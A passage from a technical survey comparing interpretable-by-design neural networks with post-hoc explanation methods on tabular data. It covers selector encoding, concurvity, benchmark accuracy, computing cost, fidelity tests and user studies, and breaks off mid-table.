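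Jain and Wallace have the stronger case on measuring contributions. A feature's effect depends on its vector as well as its attention weight, so a feature with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its vector adds nothing to the logit. Since the weights can't be negative, they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the logit. In a network with several layers, each vector may also contain information from other features before the later layers weight it. Attention weights can suggest which features to investigate, but perturbation is needed to establish what those features do.

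### Selectors that give away the answer

A selector network chooses which features to leave visible, and a second network predicts the class from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy can be high even when the values of the visible features are not enough to predict the class. The selector has access to every feature, so it can work out the class itself and encode it in its choice of features. Because the two networks train together, the predictor learns to infer the class from which features were chosen.

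In the example model, suppose the predictor's input marks which features are hidden. The selector could reveal x1 when the class is yes and reveal nothing otherwise. The predictor then outputs yes whenever x1 is visible, regardless of its value, and classifies all 32 inputs correctly. A user would conclude that x1 was the sole reason for every yes. But x1 never changes the class in this model if a logit of 0 counts as a yes.

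Training favors such codes because it rewards explanations that use few features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under the usual training objective reveals at most one feature. When the class is uncertain, the selector can use different masks to signal different probabilities, and 20 features allow more than a million masks.

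L2X, an early selector method from *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), was designed to choose the features that carry the most information about the model's response. On handwritten digits, it achieved 96.0% accuracy while revealing only one pixel out of 784. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from which pixel L2X chose, not from its value.

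Jethani and colleagues developed a check called EVAL-X, in which they train a separate network on inputs where each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Random masks carry no information about the class, so this network can learn only from the visible values. They then give it the features the selector chose. The table shows the accuracy on the digits with each method's own predictor and with the separate network.

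| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy of 11.4% is barely better than guessing. The researchers' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor the same way as the EVAL-X network. The selector then looks for a small set of features from which that predictor can classify the input well. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, the selector can't use them to encode the class.

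Chest X-rays gave a similar result. About half of the images showed an enlarged heart, and L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. For 50 images, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin value to choose the appropriate scan, then pass the scan but not the troponin value to the predictor. The predictor can distinguish the two cases by the type of scan it receives, so accuracy doesn't suffer,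 but the doctor never learns that troponin played a part.

In three artificial tasks with such a switch, INVASE revealed it in 38–47% of cases and L2X in 24–62%, while REAL-X always did. Ellinson and colleagues explain that INVASE's rate tends to be near half because the 0 that replaces a hidden feature can itself serve as a code. The selector can therefore hide the switch whenever the switch is in its more common setting, without losing accuracy. In their data the two settings were equally common, which fits INVASE's rate of revealing the switch about 51% of the time. Missing switches account for nearly all the relevant features that INVASE failed to find. Adding them to its explanations would have raised the share found from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

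The remedies have drawbacks. On one of the three tasks, 10.7% of the features that REAL-X revealed were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. REAL-X's predictor also has to work with any subset of the features, which becomes harder as their number grows. Hide&Seek, which replaces hidden features with random draws, provably rules out a code only if the mask hides each feature completely or not at all and the draws fit the visible features. In practice, it draws each feature independently, so a predictor could in principle use an impossible combination as a sign that something is hidden. The researchers found no evidence of this. Even when they raised the correlation between features to 0.9, Hide&Seek identified the switch in more than 99.4% of cases.

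EVAL-X doesn't catch every code either. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem more precisely. An explanation encodes the class if the choice of features provides information about the class beyond what their values provide. In the example above, if all 32 inputs are equally likely, a person with x1 = 1 has an 81% chance of being a yes. Knowing that the selector revealed x1 raises this to 100%. The paper shows that EVAL-X and two other scores don't reliably rank explanations without a code above those with one. It proposes a new score, STRIPE-X, that does.

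### When the data don't determine the curves

Additive networks avoid these failures, because a feature's term depends on nothing but that feature. Their difficulty is that the data may not determine what the terms should be. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and that the logit should rise by 3 when both go from 0 to 1. Many additive networks can do this:

| Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Rise when both are 1 | Rise if only x1 were 1 |
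|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | −97 | 3 | 100 |

The three networks make the same prediction for every person in the data, and each explanation describes its own network exactly. The networks differ only for people with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and there are no such people. Perturbation doesn't help, because changing x1 alone creates such a person and gives the same 3, 1.5 or 100. A contribution of 100 would therefore badly mislead someone who wanted to know how strongly x1 is associated with the outcome.

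Statisticians call this problem concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines data as having concurvity if we can choose a curve for each feature, not all of them zero, so that the curves and some constant add up to zero on every row. Adding these curves and the constant to an additive model doesn't change its predictions on the data. In the table above, adding 97 to the contribution of x1 and subtracting 97 from that of x2 turns the first network into the third.

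Concurvity, where a curve can turn one feature into another, can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. For example, a variable with a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero has no correlation with its absolute value, but a V-shaped curve turns the first into the second. Neural networks are especially prone to concurvity because they can learn almost any curve. Some developers also introduce it through their choice of inputs. *Breaking the Black Box* (2025) describes an earthquake model that uses both the distance to the fault and its logarithm, each of which determines the other.

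Approximate concurvity is more common in real data. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) discusses houses in California, where the average number of rooms and the average number of bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of the two features' curves well in the range where real houses lie, but they don't determine each curve separately. Centring each curve at zero doesn't solve this, because it fixes only the curve's height.

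Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity with a penalty that they add to the training loss:

penalty = λ × average of |correlation of f_i(x_i) and f_j(x_j)| over all pairs of features

For the identical features above, the correlation between the two curves' outputs is 1 for the even split and −1 for 100 and −97, so both splits receive the full penalty. The penalty is zero when x2 has a flat curve, so it favors giving all 3 points to one feature. Asashiba and colleagues choose the smallest average squared effects when columns are identical, which would give each feature 1.5. Both rules produce a definite answer, but the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

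In a simulation where only the first of two features affected the outcome, the network trained with the penalty usually selected that feature when the two had a correlation of 0.9. When the features were identical, which one it selected varied with the random starting weights.

Siems and colleagues trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on California house prices. Without the penalty, the curves for the number of households and the population largely canceled each other out, so both features appeared to have large effects. The penalty made both effects small but hardly changed the curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features. In a related test on the same data, the average correlation between the curves' outputs fell from about 0.2 to 0.05. The penalty increased the typical error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. On a census dataset, the curves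 were already almost uncorrelated, so there was little to correct.

The penalty made the importance scores more consistent between runs, but for correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, the scores fell into two clusters, because some networks relied on one feature and the rest on the other. A single network trained with this penalty therefore makes the choice of feature look more certain than it is, because its curves don't show that other runs relied on the other feature.

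Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, criticize the penalty on this ground and add that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. For example, in an experiment by Siems and colleagues with a feature and its absolute value, the penalty reduced the correlation between the curves' outputs from 0.92 to −0.03, but the second output was still roughly the absolute value of the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing every form of dependence instead of correlation alone.

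A network's prediction error wouldn't show a user which features to trust. Zhang and colleagues generated an outcome from three features, one of which was nearly the square of a fourth feature that had no direct effect. An additive network with the three correct features had an average error of 0.528. Replacing the near-square with the fourth feature gave an average error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The two networks predicted almost equally well, but their built-in contributions attributed the outcome to different features.

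Work from 2026 has done more to clarify the problem than to solve it. *The Quadrilateral Loss* introduces a penalty that pushes an ordinary network towards additivity, and proposes combining it with the concurvity penalty, but doesn't test the combination. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers a correction after training that removes from one term everything the other features can predict. This gives a unique answer but can remove real effects. If low income leads to debt and debt leads to default, income can predict part of debt's effect, and the correction would delete that part from debt's term.

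Zhang and colleagues recommend giving domain experts several models that predict about equally well. The experts can see which curves stay the same across the models, and they may know from outside the data which of two interchangeable features could really affect the outcome.

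## How do the two approaches compare on accuracy, computing cost and fidelity?

Developers often choose an unrestricted network because they expect an interpretable one to be less accurate. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, argues that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. It reports that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tabular data.

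Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) give a different reason in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*. Post-hoc explainers systematically disagree about the same predictions of the same model, yet applications in healthcare and education tend to rely on a single explainer. Swamy and colleagues want neural networks that are interpretable by design rather than a return to traditional models.

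Post-hoc methods can disagree without either being wrong, so disagreement is weaker evidence against them than it seems. For x4 in the example model, one-at-a-time perturbation gives 0 and the Shapley value is 2. Both values are exact, but they measure different things. Building an interpretable network doesn't settle which measure to use. Several sets of input-dependent weights can produce the same logits with different feature contributions, and the user sees only the set that training happened to produce.

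Sokol and Vogt object that built-in interpretability has no widely accepted definition, depends on where people use the model, and isn't clearly separate from post-hoc explanation. According to the lecture slides of LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a linear model with many features and interactions can be hard to interpret, and interpretable models don't supply every kind of explanation, such as which change would reverse a decision.

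*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises developers to start with a linear model or a decision tree, move on to an additive model, and measure how much accuracy each step adds. These measurements show how much accuracy developers would give up for interpretability on their own dataset, which no general claim about the trade-off can establish.

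### Accuracy on tabular data

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated additive models to test the assumption that black boxes predict better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) calls the results strong evidence against a trade-off, but notes that the comparison covered a narrow set of datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model.

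Billa and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 regression datasets, the ranking was fairly consistent. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model built from small decision trees, performed best. On the 79 binary classification datasets, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which method would do best on it, so developers of classifiers have to try several. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable one.

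Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. They use four collections of classification datasets, which contain 386 datasets in total, counting a dataset once for each collection it appears in. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
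|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.738 | 0.780 |
| Neural additive model | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| EBM, no pair terms | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| RealMLP | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.816 |
| CatBoost | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| TICL3 | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.830 | 0.839 |

RealMLP is an ordinary, unrestricted neural network with carefully chosen default settings. CatBoost uses boosted decision trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many datasets. It takes a new table's labeled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. TICL3 is the interpretable method that Eisenberg and colleagues propose.

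Replacing the straight lines of logistic regression with curves raises accuracy by 2.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Moving from the neural additive model to RealMLP, which allows arbitrary interactions between features, adds only 0.3 to 1.9 points, and the EBM beats RealMLP on two of the four collections. TabICLv2 beats the neural additive model by 2.1 to 5.6 points, but part of that gap comes from TabICLv2's earlier training rather than from interactions.

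These figures may understate how much interactions improve accuracy. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, and a network needs many examples to learn an interaction. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive on tabular data mainly when the dataset is small, and are less accurate when interactions among many features dominate. On the other hand, Eisenberg's team didn't tune any of the models to each dataset, and they ran the EBM without the pair terms that can recover some of the lost accuracy.

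An average loss of one or two points also hides large losses on particular datasets. The best least-squares additive fit to the example model misses 32% of the variance in the logit, so the average is a poor guide for a developer whose data resemble that model.

### TICL3: a new linear model for every prediction

TICL3 stands for Tabular In-Context Local Linear Learning. It tries to keep most of TabICLv2's accuracy while making the final prediction with a linear model:

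1. Split the training rows into five parts. Use TabICLv2 to predict each part from the labels of the other four, and store two results for every row: the class probabilities and an internal vector that represents the row.
2. Fit one linear model to the stored probabilities of all the rows.
3. For a new row, compute its vector and find the 400 training rows with the most similar vectors.
4. Fit a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those 400 rows, giving the most similar rows the most weight.
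5. Add the coefficients of the two models, and apply the resulting linear model to the new row.

TabICLv2 supplies the targets and the choice of similar rows, but the linear model makes the prediction. The contribution of feature i to a class's score is

contribution of i = w_i × (value of i − average value of i)

where w_i is the combined coefficient. The contributions and a baseline sum exactly to the score. Because the targets are probabilities, the score is on the probability scale and not the logit scale. It can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so TICL3 clips it and then rescales the classes' scores to sum to 1. The contributions explain the score before these two steps.

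The baseline includes the local model's constant, so it differs from person to person. An income contribution of 0.1 may have raised one applicant's score from 0.3 and another's from 0.6.

TICL3 was within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. But its contributions leave out a feature's influence on which 400 rows the method finds, and those rows affect all the coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the whole pipeline may still use a feature whose coefficient is zero.

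This can happen with a gate, a feature whose sign determines which of two formulas produces the outcome, as in three of the researchers' artificial tasks. If the gate has the same sign in all 400 similar rows, it hardly matters among them and may get a small coefficient, even though it determined which formula applied. One-at-a-time perturbation reruns all the steps, so it would detect a change of formula if the two formulas gave different results for that row.

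An experiment on ten of the CC-18 datasets suggests that much of TICL3's accuracy comes from choosing similar rows. The full method was 89.9% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the shared linear model alone. The local model alone was 90.2% accurate, but all of its coefficients were zero for 32% of the rows. For those rows, it predicted a weighted average for similar rows and gave no feature contributions. Adding the shared model supplies the missing contributions without improving the predictions, so a full list of contributions may explain little of why TICL3 is accurate.

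### Running time

Eisenberg and colleagues also measured how long it takes to predict and explain a row, applying several post-hoc methods to the same TICL3 predictor. The learned explainers in the table, such as INVASE and REAL-X, are networks that must first be trained on each dataset. The last line, for one-at-a-time perturbation, is a calculated estimate because the researchers didn't test that method.

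| Method | Extra setup per dataset | Time per row | Total for 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICL3's own contributions | None | 0.027 s | 1.3 s |
| Learned explainers | 41–105 s | 0.027–0.028 s | 42–106 s |
| LIME | Under 0.01 s | 14.6 s | 12 minutes |
| KernelSHAP | 1 s | 53.7 s | 45 minutes |
| One-at-a-time, 20 features (estimate) | None | 0.57 s | 28 s |

The number of predictions explains nearly all the differences in computing time. LIME made 500 altered copies of each row. KernelSHAP used 64 subsets of features with 32 background rows each, or 2,048 combinations. Dividing the times by these counts gives 29 milliseconds for LIME and 26 for KernelSHAP, about as long as a single TICL3 prediction.

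One-at-a-time perturbation with a single baseline value needs p + 1 predictions to explain one row with p features. At 27 milliseconds per prediction, a row with 20 features takes 0.57 seconds. Averaging over 100 random replacements per feature would take 54 seconds, as long as KernelSHAP, and testing every pair of features once with a single baseline would take 5.7 seconds. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the simplest version would take 21 seconds. With 20 features, the fastest learned explainer would take less total time than the simplest version after about 76 rows, including setup.

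The absolute times depend on TICL3's speed, and TICL3 is slow because it fits a new linear model for every altered row. An ordinary neural network can process thousands of altered rows at once, so 21 predictions would take almost no time. The ratio of 21 predictions to one is more informative than the number of seconds, and it matters most when predictions take a lot of computation or explanations have to be immediate.

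Built-in explanations can also slow down every prediction, including those that nobody needs explained. On the CC-18 datasets, TabICLv2 took 0.7 seconds to predict a whole test set with its fastest setting, and TICL3 took 6.8 seconds. If time grows in proportion to the number of rows, a bank whose model uses 20 features would save time by using TabICLv2 and perturbing one feature at a time if it explained fewer than about 41% of its decisions. A faster version of TICL3, which uses 30 similar rows instead of 400, took 1.5 seconds, which would lower that threshold to about 5%.

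Some interpretable models also take longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax" and found it in models that explicitly search for a sparse structure, such as the smallest accurate decision tree.

### Deletion tests

A fast explanation of an accurate model can still misdescribe the model. An additive network's contributions are exact, so they don't need to be tested for this, but other explanations do. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 ways to score explanations and called fidelity the foundation of the whole process. They also cite several studies that found widely used scores unreliable.

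Deletion tests are among the most common. The analyst ranks the features by their scores, replaces them with baseline values one after another, starting with the highest, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. These are the logits of the example model when the input is all ones and ties go to the feature with the lower number:

| Features deleted | Order from one-at-a-time scores: x2, x3, x1, x4, x5 | Order from Shapley values: x4, x5, x2, x3, x1 |
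|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 |

If the test stops after one deletion, one-at-a-time perturbation wins, and no method could beat it, because it ranks the features by exactly what the test measures. From the second deletion on, the Shapley order does better, so the result depends on how many features the test deletes. A deletion test is itself a perturbation experiment, so it also depends on the baseline and can create inputs unlike any in the network's training data.

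Eisenberg and colleagues replaced up to ten features with their averages. Their score was the rank correlation between the number of features replaced and the total fall in the predicted class's probability. It measures how consistently the probability falls but not how far, so a series of tiny drops can get a perfect score. REAL-X scored highest, at 0.534. TICL3's contributions scored 0.470, LIME 0.449 and KernelSHAP 0.384.

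In the experiment on parts of TICL3, the shared linear model scored 0.610 on deletion and the full method 0.530, although the shared model was 14 percentage points less accurate. Each model was tested with its own feature contributions. A plausible reason for the gap is that deleting a feature from a fixed linear model lowers the class score by exactly that feature's contribution, whereas in the full method a deletion can also change the similar rows and the coefficients. A deletion test can therefore give a simple, inaccurate model a higher score than one that people would want to use.

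A second test in the same study gave a very different ranking. The researchers kept up to ten of the highest-ranked features in each row, replaced the rest with averages, and trained a simple classifier to reproduce TICL3's predicted classes. TICL3's contributions scored highest at 0.886, LIME scored 0.813, and REAL-X scored lowest at 0.500. But this classifier can learn from which features were kept as well as from their values, much as a predictor can learn to infer the class from a selector network's choice of features. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't run a control to rule it out.

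### Retraining and infidelity

Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. The analyst deletes the highest-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new network, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained without those features, a drop in accuracy means they held information the remaining features lacked.

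Like LOCO, which also retrains, this test tells us more about the data than about the original network. If the original network uses only one of two duplicate columns, a correct explanation ranks that column first but gets a bad score, because the new network can use the other. When the analyst deletes different features from different rows, the new network can also learn from which features are missing. This test requires the most computation because it trains a new network for every method and every number of deletions.

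Infidelity, the average squared gap between predicted and actual changes, uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in the same year. When the analyst sets several features to the baseline, the predicted change is the sum of their scores. The choice of altered inputs can decide the winner, as the all-ones case of the example model shows:

| Altered inputs | One-at-a-time scores | Shapley values |
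|---|---|---|
| One feature set to 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Any subset set to 0, all equally likely | 4.75 | 1.625 |

One-at-a-time scores are perfect by definition for single changes, but they do badly on random subsets because they double-count the AND term and miss the OR term. No list of five numbers could reach zero on the second line, because the actual changes aren't additive. Training can also target this measure directly, as local fidelity regularization does.

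To interpret a low infidelity score, a reader therefore needs to know which changes the researchers made. The first line is the relevant test for an applicant who can change only one thing, while the second comes closer for one who might change several.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also build a test case whose correct explanation is known in advance. They still have to define "correct", and their definition can favor one kind of method.

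Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on about four million artificial rows with three features, each taking one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step. Every altered row was therefore a possible input, and they needed no outside baseline. The table shows how similar each method's scores are to these true importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

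| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Derivatives | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

LORE builds rules around a prediction, and Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT to deal with saturation. The derivatives do best largely because true importance is defined as the change in output when one feature moves by 0.01, a step so small that the change is almost exactly the derivative times 0.01. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP compared the input with a baseline of zero, so they measured something different. Perturbing one feature at a time by the same small step would have scored 1, because it computes true importance as defined.

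In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so they know exactly how each one works. Each network tests one kind of behavior. They also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table gives the average squared error of the explanations for three kinds of interaction. In the switch task, a yes/no feature determines the weight of a numerical one.

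| Method | Switch: by hand | Switch: trained | AND: by hand | AND: trained | OR: by hand | OR: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, linear fit | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Derivative times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.066 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
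| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.355 | 0.187 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

Integrated Gradients makes no errors on the hand-built networks but loses its advantage on the trained ones, where its errors are close to those of sampled Shapley values. So a method that works on one network that computes AND won't necessarily work on another.

Too few samples are a more likely cause of KernelSHAP's large errors than its use of a linear model, the explanation Lee and colleagues give. The linear model can't be the whole reason, because KernelSHAP's regression recovers the exact Shapley values if it includes every subset, and sampled Shapley values had much smaller errors.

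Measured accuracy also depends on how the true contributions are defined. Suppose the numerical feature is 2, and its weight is 3 when the switch is on and 1 when it is off. With the switch on, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues turn on the switch first, which changes nothing while the numerical feature is 0, and then add the numerical feature. The switch therefore gets 0 points and the numerical feature gets all 6. Shapley values average over both orders, giving the switch 2 and the numerical feature 4. One-at-a-time perturbation gives them 4 and 6. The benchmark counts both results as errors, although each is correct under its own method's rule.

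In another task, one feature cancels another, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a fever reducer. Here Lee and colleagues use the opposite order. They define the true answer by adding the canceled feature first, so it gets its full effect and the canceling feature gets the same amount with the opposite sign. In the hand-built networks, derivative-based methods gave both features 0, for an error of 0.175. Sampled Shapley values had the smallest error, 0.055. One-at-a-time perturbation would be right about the canceling feature but would give the canceled feature 0, since changing that feature has no effect while the canceling one is present.

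Lee and colleagues tested one-at-a-time perturbation on text, but not on tabular data. They trained a language model to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a certain rare word. Removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000 at finding that word, compared with 0.669 for sampled Shapley values and 0.040 for Integrated Gradients. This is an ideal case for one-at-a-time perturbation, because a single feature determines the output and no other feature can replace it. With a second version of the model, which responded to the word less reliably, removal was still best but scored only 0.078.

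Because the correct answers for the hand-built networks were known, they also revealed a fault in a popular library's version of DeepLIFT that users would otherwise have had no reason to suspect. This version had an error of 62.9 on a task where it should have had none. The library normalized the scores when explaining probabilities, whereas the original method normalizes them when explaining logits. Explaining the logits with normalization reduced the error to zero.

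Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether explanations identify the features that generated the outcomes. On four artificial tasks, they gave each method the number of features to select and computed F1, which penalizes both missing relevant features and selecting irrelevant ones. The average F1 was 0.54 for TICL3, 0.49 for MAPLE (another method that fits local linear models) and 0.46 for the EBM. Post-hoc explanations of TabICLv2 scored higher, averaging 0.71 with LIME, 0.65 with Integrated Gradients and 0.60 with KernelSHAP.

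The researchers include the post-hoc results only for reference, because those scores don't determine any prediction. That distinction matters to a customer who wants to know how a bank's model reached its decision. But a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease has no reason to prefer scores that determine predictions, and would have done better on these tasks with a black box and LIME. LIME's lead comes partly from one task in which features outside the official answer also help to predict the outcome, but it also led on the other three, though only barely on one.

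### A built-in layer against one-at-a-time ablation

In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026) use the same data to compare a built-in design, the feature selection layer, with one-at-a-time perturbation, which they call feature ablation. The layer sits between the inputs and the rest of the network and multiplies each feature by its own weight. The weights start equal and train with the network, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to 1. A larger weight is supposed to mean a more important feature.

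The layer has one weight per feature for the whole dataset, so it can't explain an individual prediction or show whether a feature raised or lowered it. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If the layer doubles income's weight and the next layer halves the weights it applies to income, every prediction stays the same. The penalty fixes only the sum of the weights, so one feature's weight can still grow while another's shrinks.

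Suwa and colleagues also tried a post-hoc version, which attaches the layer to an already trained network and trains only the new weights. The rest of the network stays fixed, so it can't compensate for changes in the layer.

The first test used the exclusive-or problem with 48 irrelevant features added. The built-in layer, its post-hoc version and ablation all ranked the two relevant features highest every time. Ablation can succeed here because it starts from complete inputs.

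The second dataset, SynthA, had 30 relevant features out of 100. The 30 features with the largest weights in the built-in layer were exactly the relevant ones. Ablation and the other established post-hoc methods identified 96–99% of them, and the post-hoc layer identified 91%. Ablation was applied to a different network, without the built-in layer. The network with that layer was also the most accurate, so its advantage in identifying features may come partly from having learned the task better.

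On a spam dataset with 3,000 word counts as features, by contrast, the network without the layer was slightly more accurate (97.6% against 96.8%), and the built-in rankings were much less stable. When the researchers retrained on different parts of the data, the average rank correlation between the resulting lists was 0.157 for the built-in layer and 0.312 for its post-hoc version, compared with 0.553–0.741 for the other methods. The lists' top 100 words overlapped to a similar extent for all methods, so much of the instability probably concerns words that hardly matter.

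Rankings were even less stable on data on the activity of 22,284 genes in 48 liver samples. The rank correlation between runs was 0.017 for the built-in layer, whose full ranking was therefore almost random from one run to the next, and 0.649 for ablation. The average overlap between lists of the top 100 genes, where 1 means identical lists, was 0.174 for the built-in layer, 0.261 for ablation and 0.472 for the post-hoc layer. A biologist who can follow up on only a few genes should therefore retrain the network several times and keep the genes that recur, whichever method produces the list.

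## Do people read built-in explanations better than post-hoc ones?

In a direct comparison from 2020, data scientists read the plots of an additive model more accurately than SHAP plots, but few understood what either kind of plot measured. Later experiments have tested related but different questions, so there is still little evidence on whether readers benefit when feature contributions are built into the model.

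People may use an explanation to predict the model's output for a new case, notice when the model is wrong, or find a change that would reverse a decision. A full set of shape functions is the most useful explanation for predicting a new output. The reader finds each feature's value on its curve, adds the heights and the constant, and checks whether the total is above 0. A ranked list of scores for one prediction helps much less, because it covers only one value of each feature.

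Curves can also help people notice mistakes because they show implausible behavior anywhere in a feature's range, such as default risk falling as debt rises. A ranked list shows a mistake only if it affects the case being explained.

The most reliable way to find out what would reverse a decision is to change the input and rerun the model. In an additive network, the curve gives the same answer without a rerun. A ranked list of Shapley values can mislead here, as it does for x4 in the example model, because the values don't show the effect of changing one feature alone.

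### Additive plots against SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used plots of an additive model and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had carelessly filled in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38.

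Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about the spike. One user of the additive model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the study's six issues, yet rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, again giving each person only one of the tools. Users of the additive model correctly answered more multiple-choice questions about the plots, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. But these questions tested whether people could read the display, for example by naming the third most important feature, and not whether they could predict the model's output for a new person.

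Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on plots of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so on plots of a feature's effect. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

A weakness of the comparison is that the SHAP plots explained a different model, made of boosted trees, because computing SHAP values for the additive model would have taken too long. The two models were about equally accurate (0.904 and 0.907), but their explanations contained different numbers and the two tools drew them differently. The additive model's advantage may therefore come from better graphics. Shapley values for an additive model can equal its built-in contributions, so a fairer experiment would show people the same numbers in both visual designs.

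### Does seeing the model help people catch its mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so the difference was in the presentation.

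In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none. Neither display made people follow the model more closely when that would have improved their estimates.

To test whether people could catch a model's mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's coefficients gave estimates closer to this prediction than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

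The coefficients probably distracted people from the strange layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. A bank could likewise flag unusual applications and ask its staff to assess each application before they see the model's explanation.

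These experiments compared a visible model with no explanation, so they don't show that built-in explanations are worse than post-hoc ones. A list of eight SHAP scores might distract people just as much.

### Newer experiments

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Some participants saw one weight per feature, others saw a small decision tree, and others saw a random mix of the two. Both displays were post-hoc approximations that matched the network on 90% of the cases shown. The weights work like an additive model whose curves are all straight lines.

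Participants first predicted the network's class for 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some and hidden in others. In 40 more, they tried to change the class by altering one feature. These are the clearest differences:

| Task | Data | Weights | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
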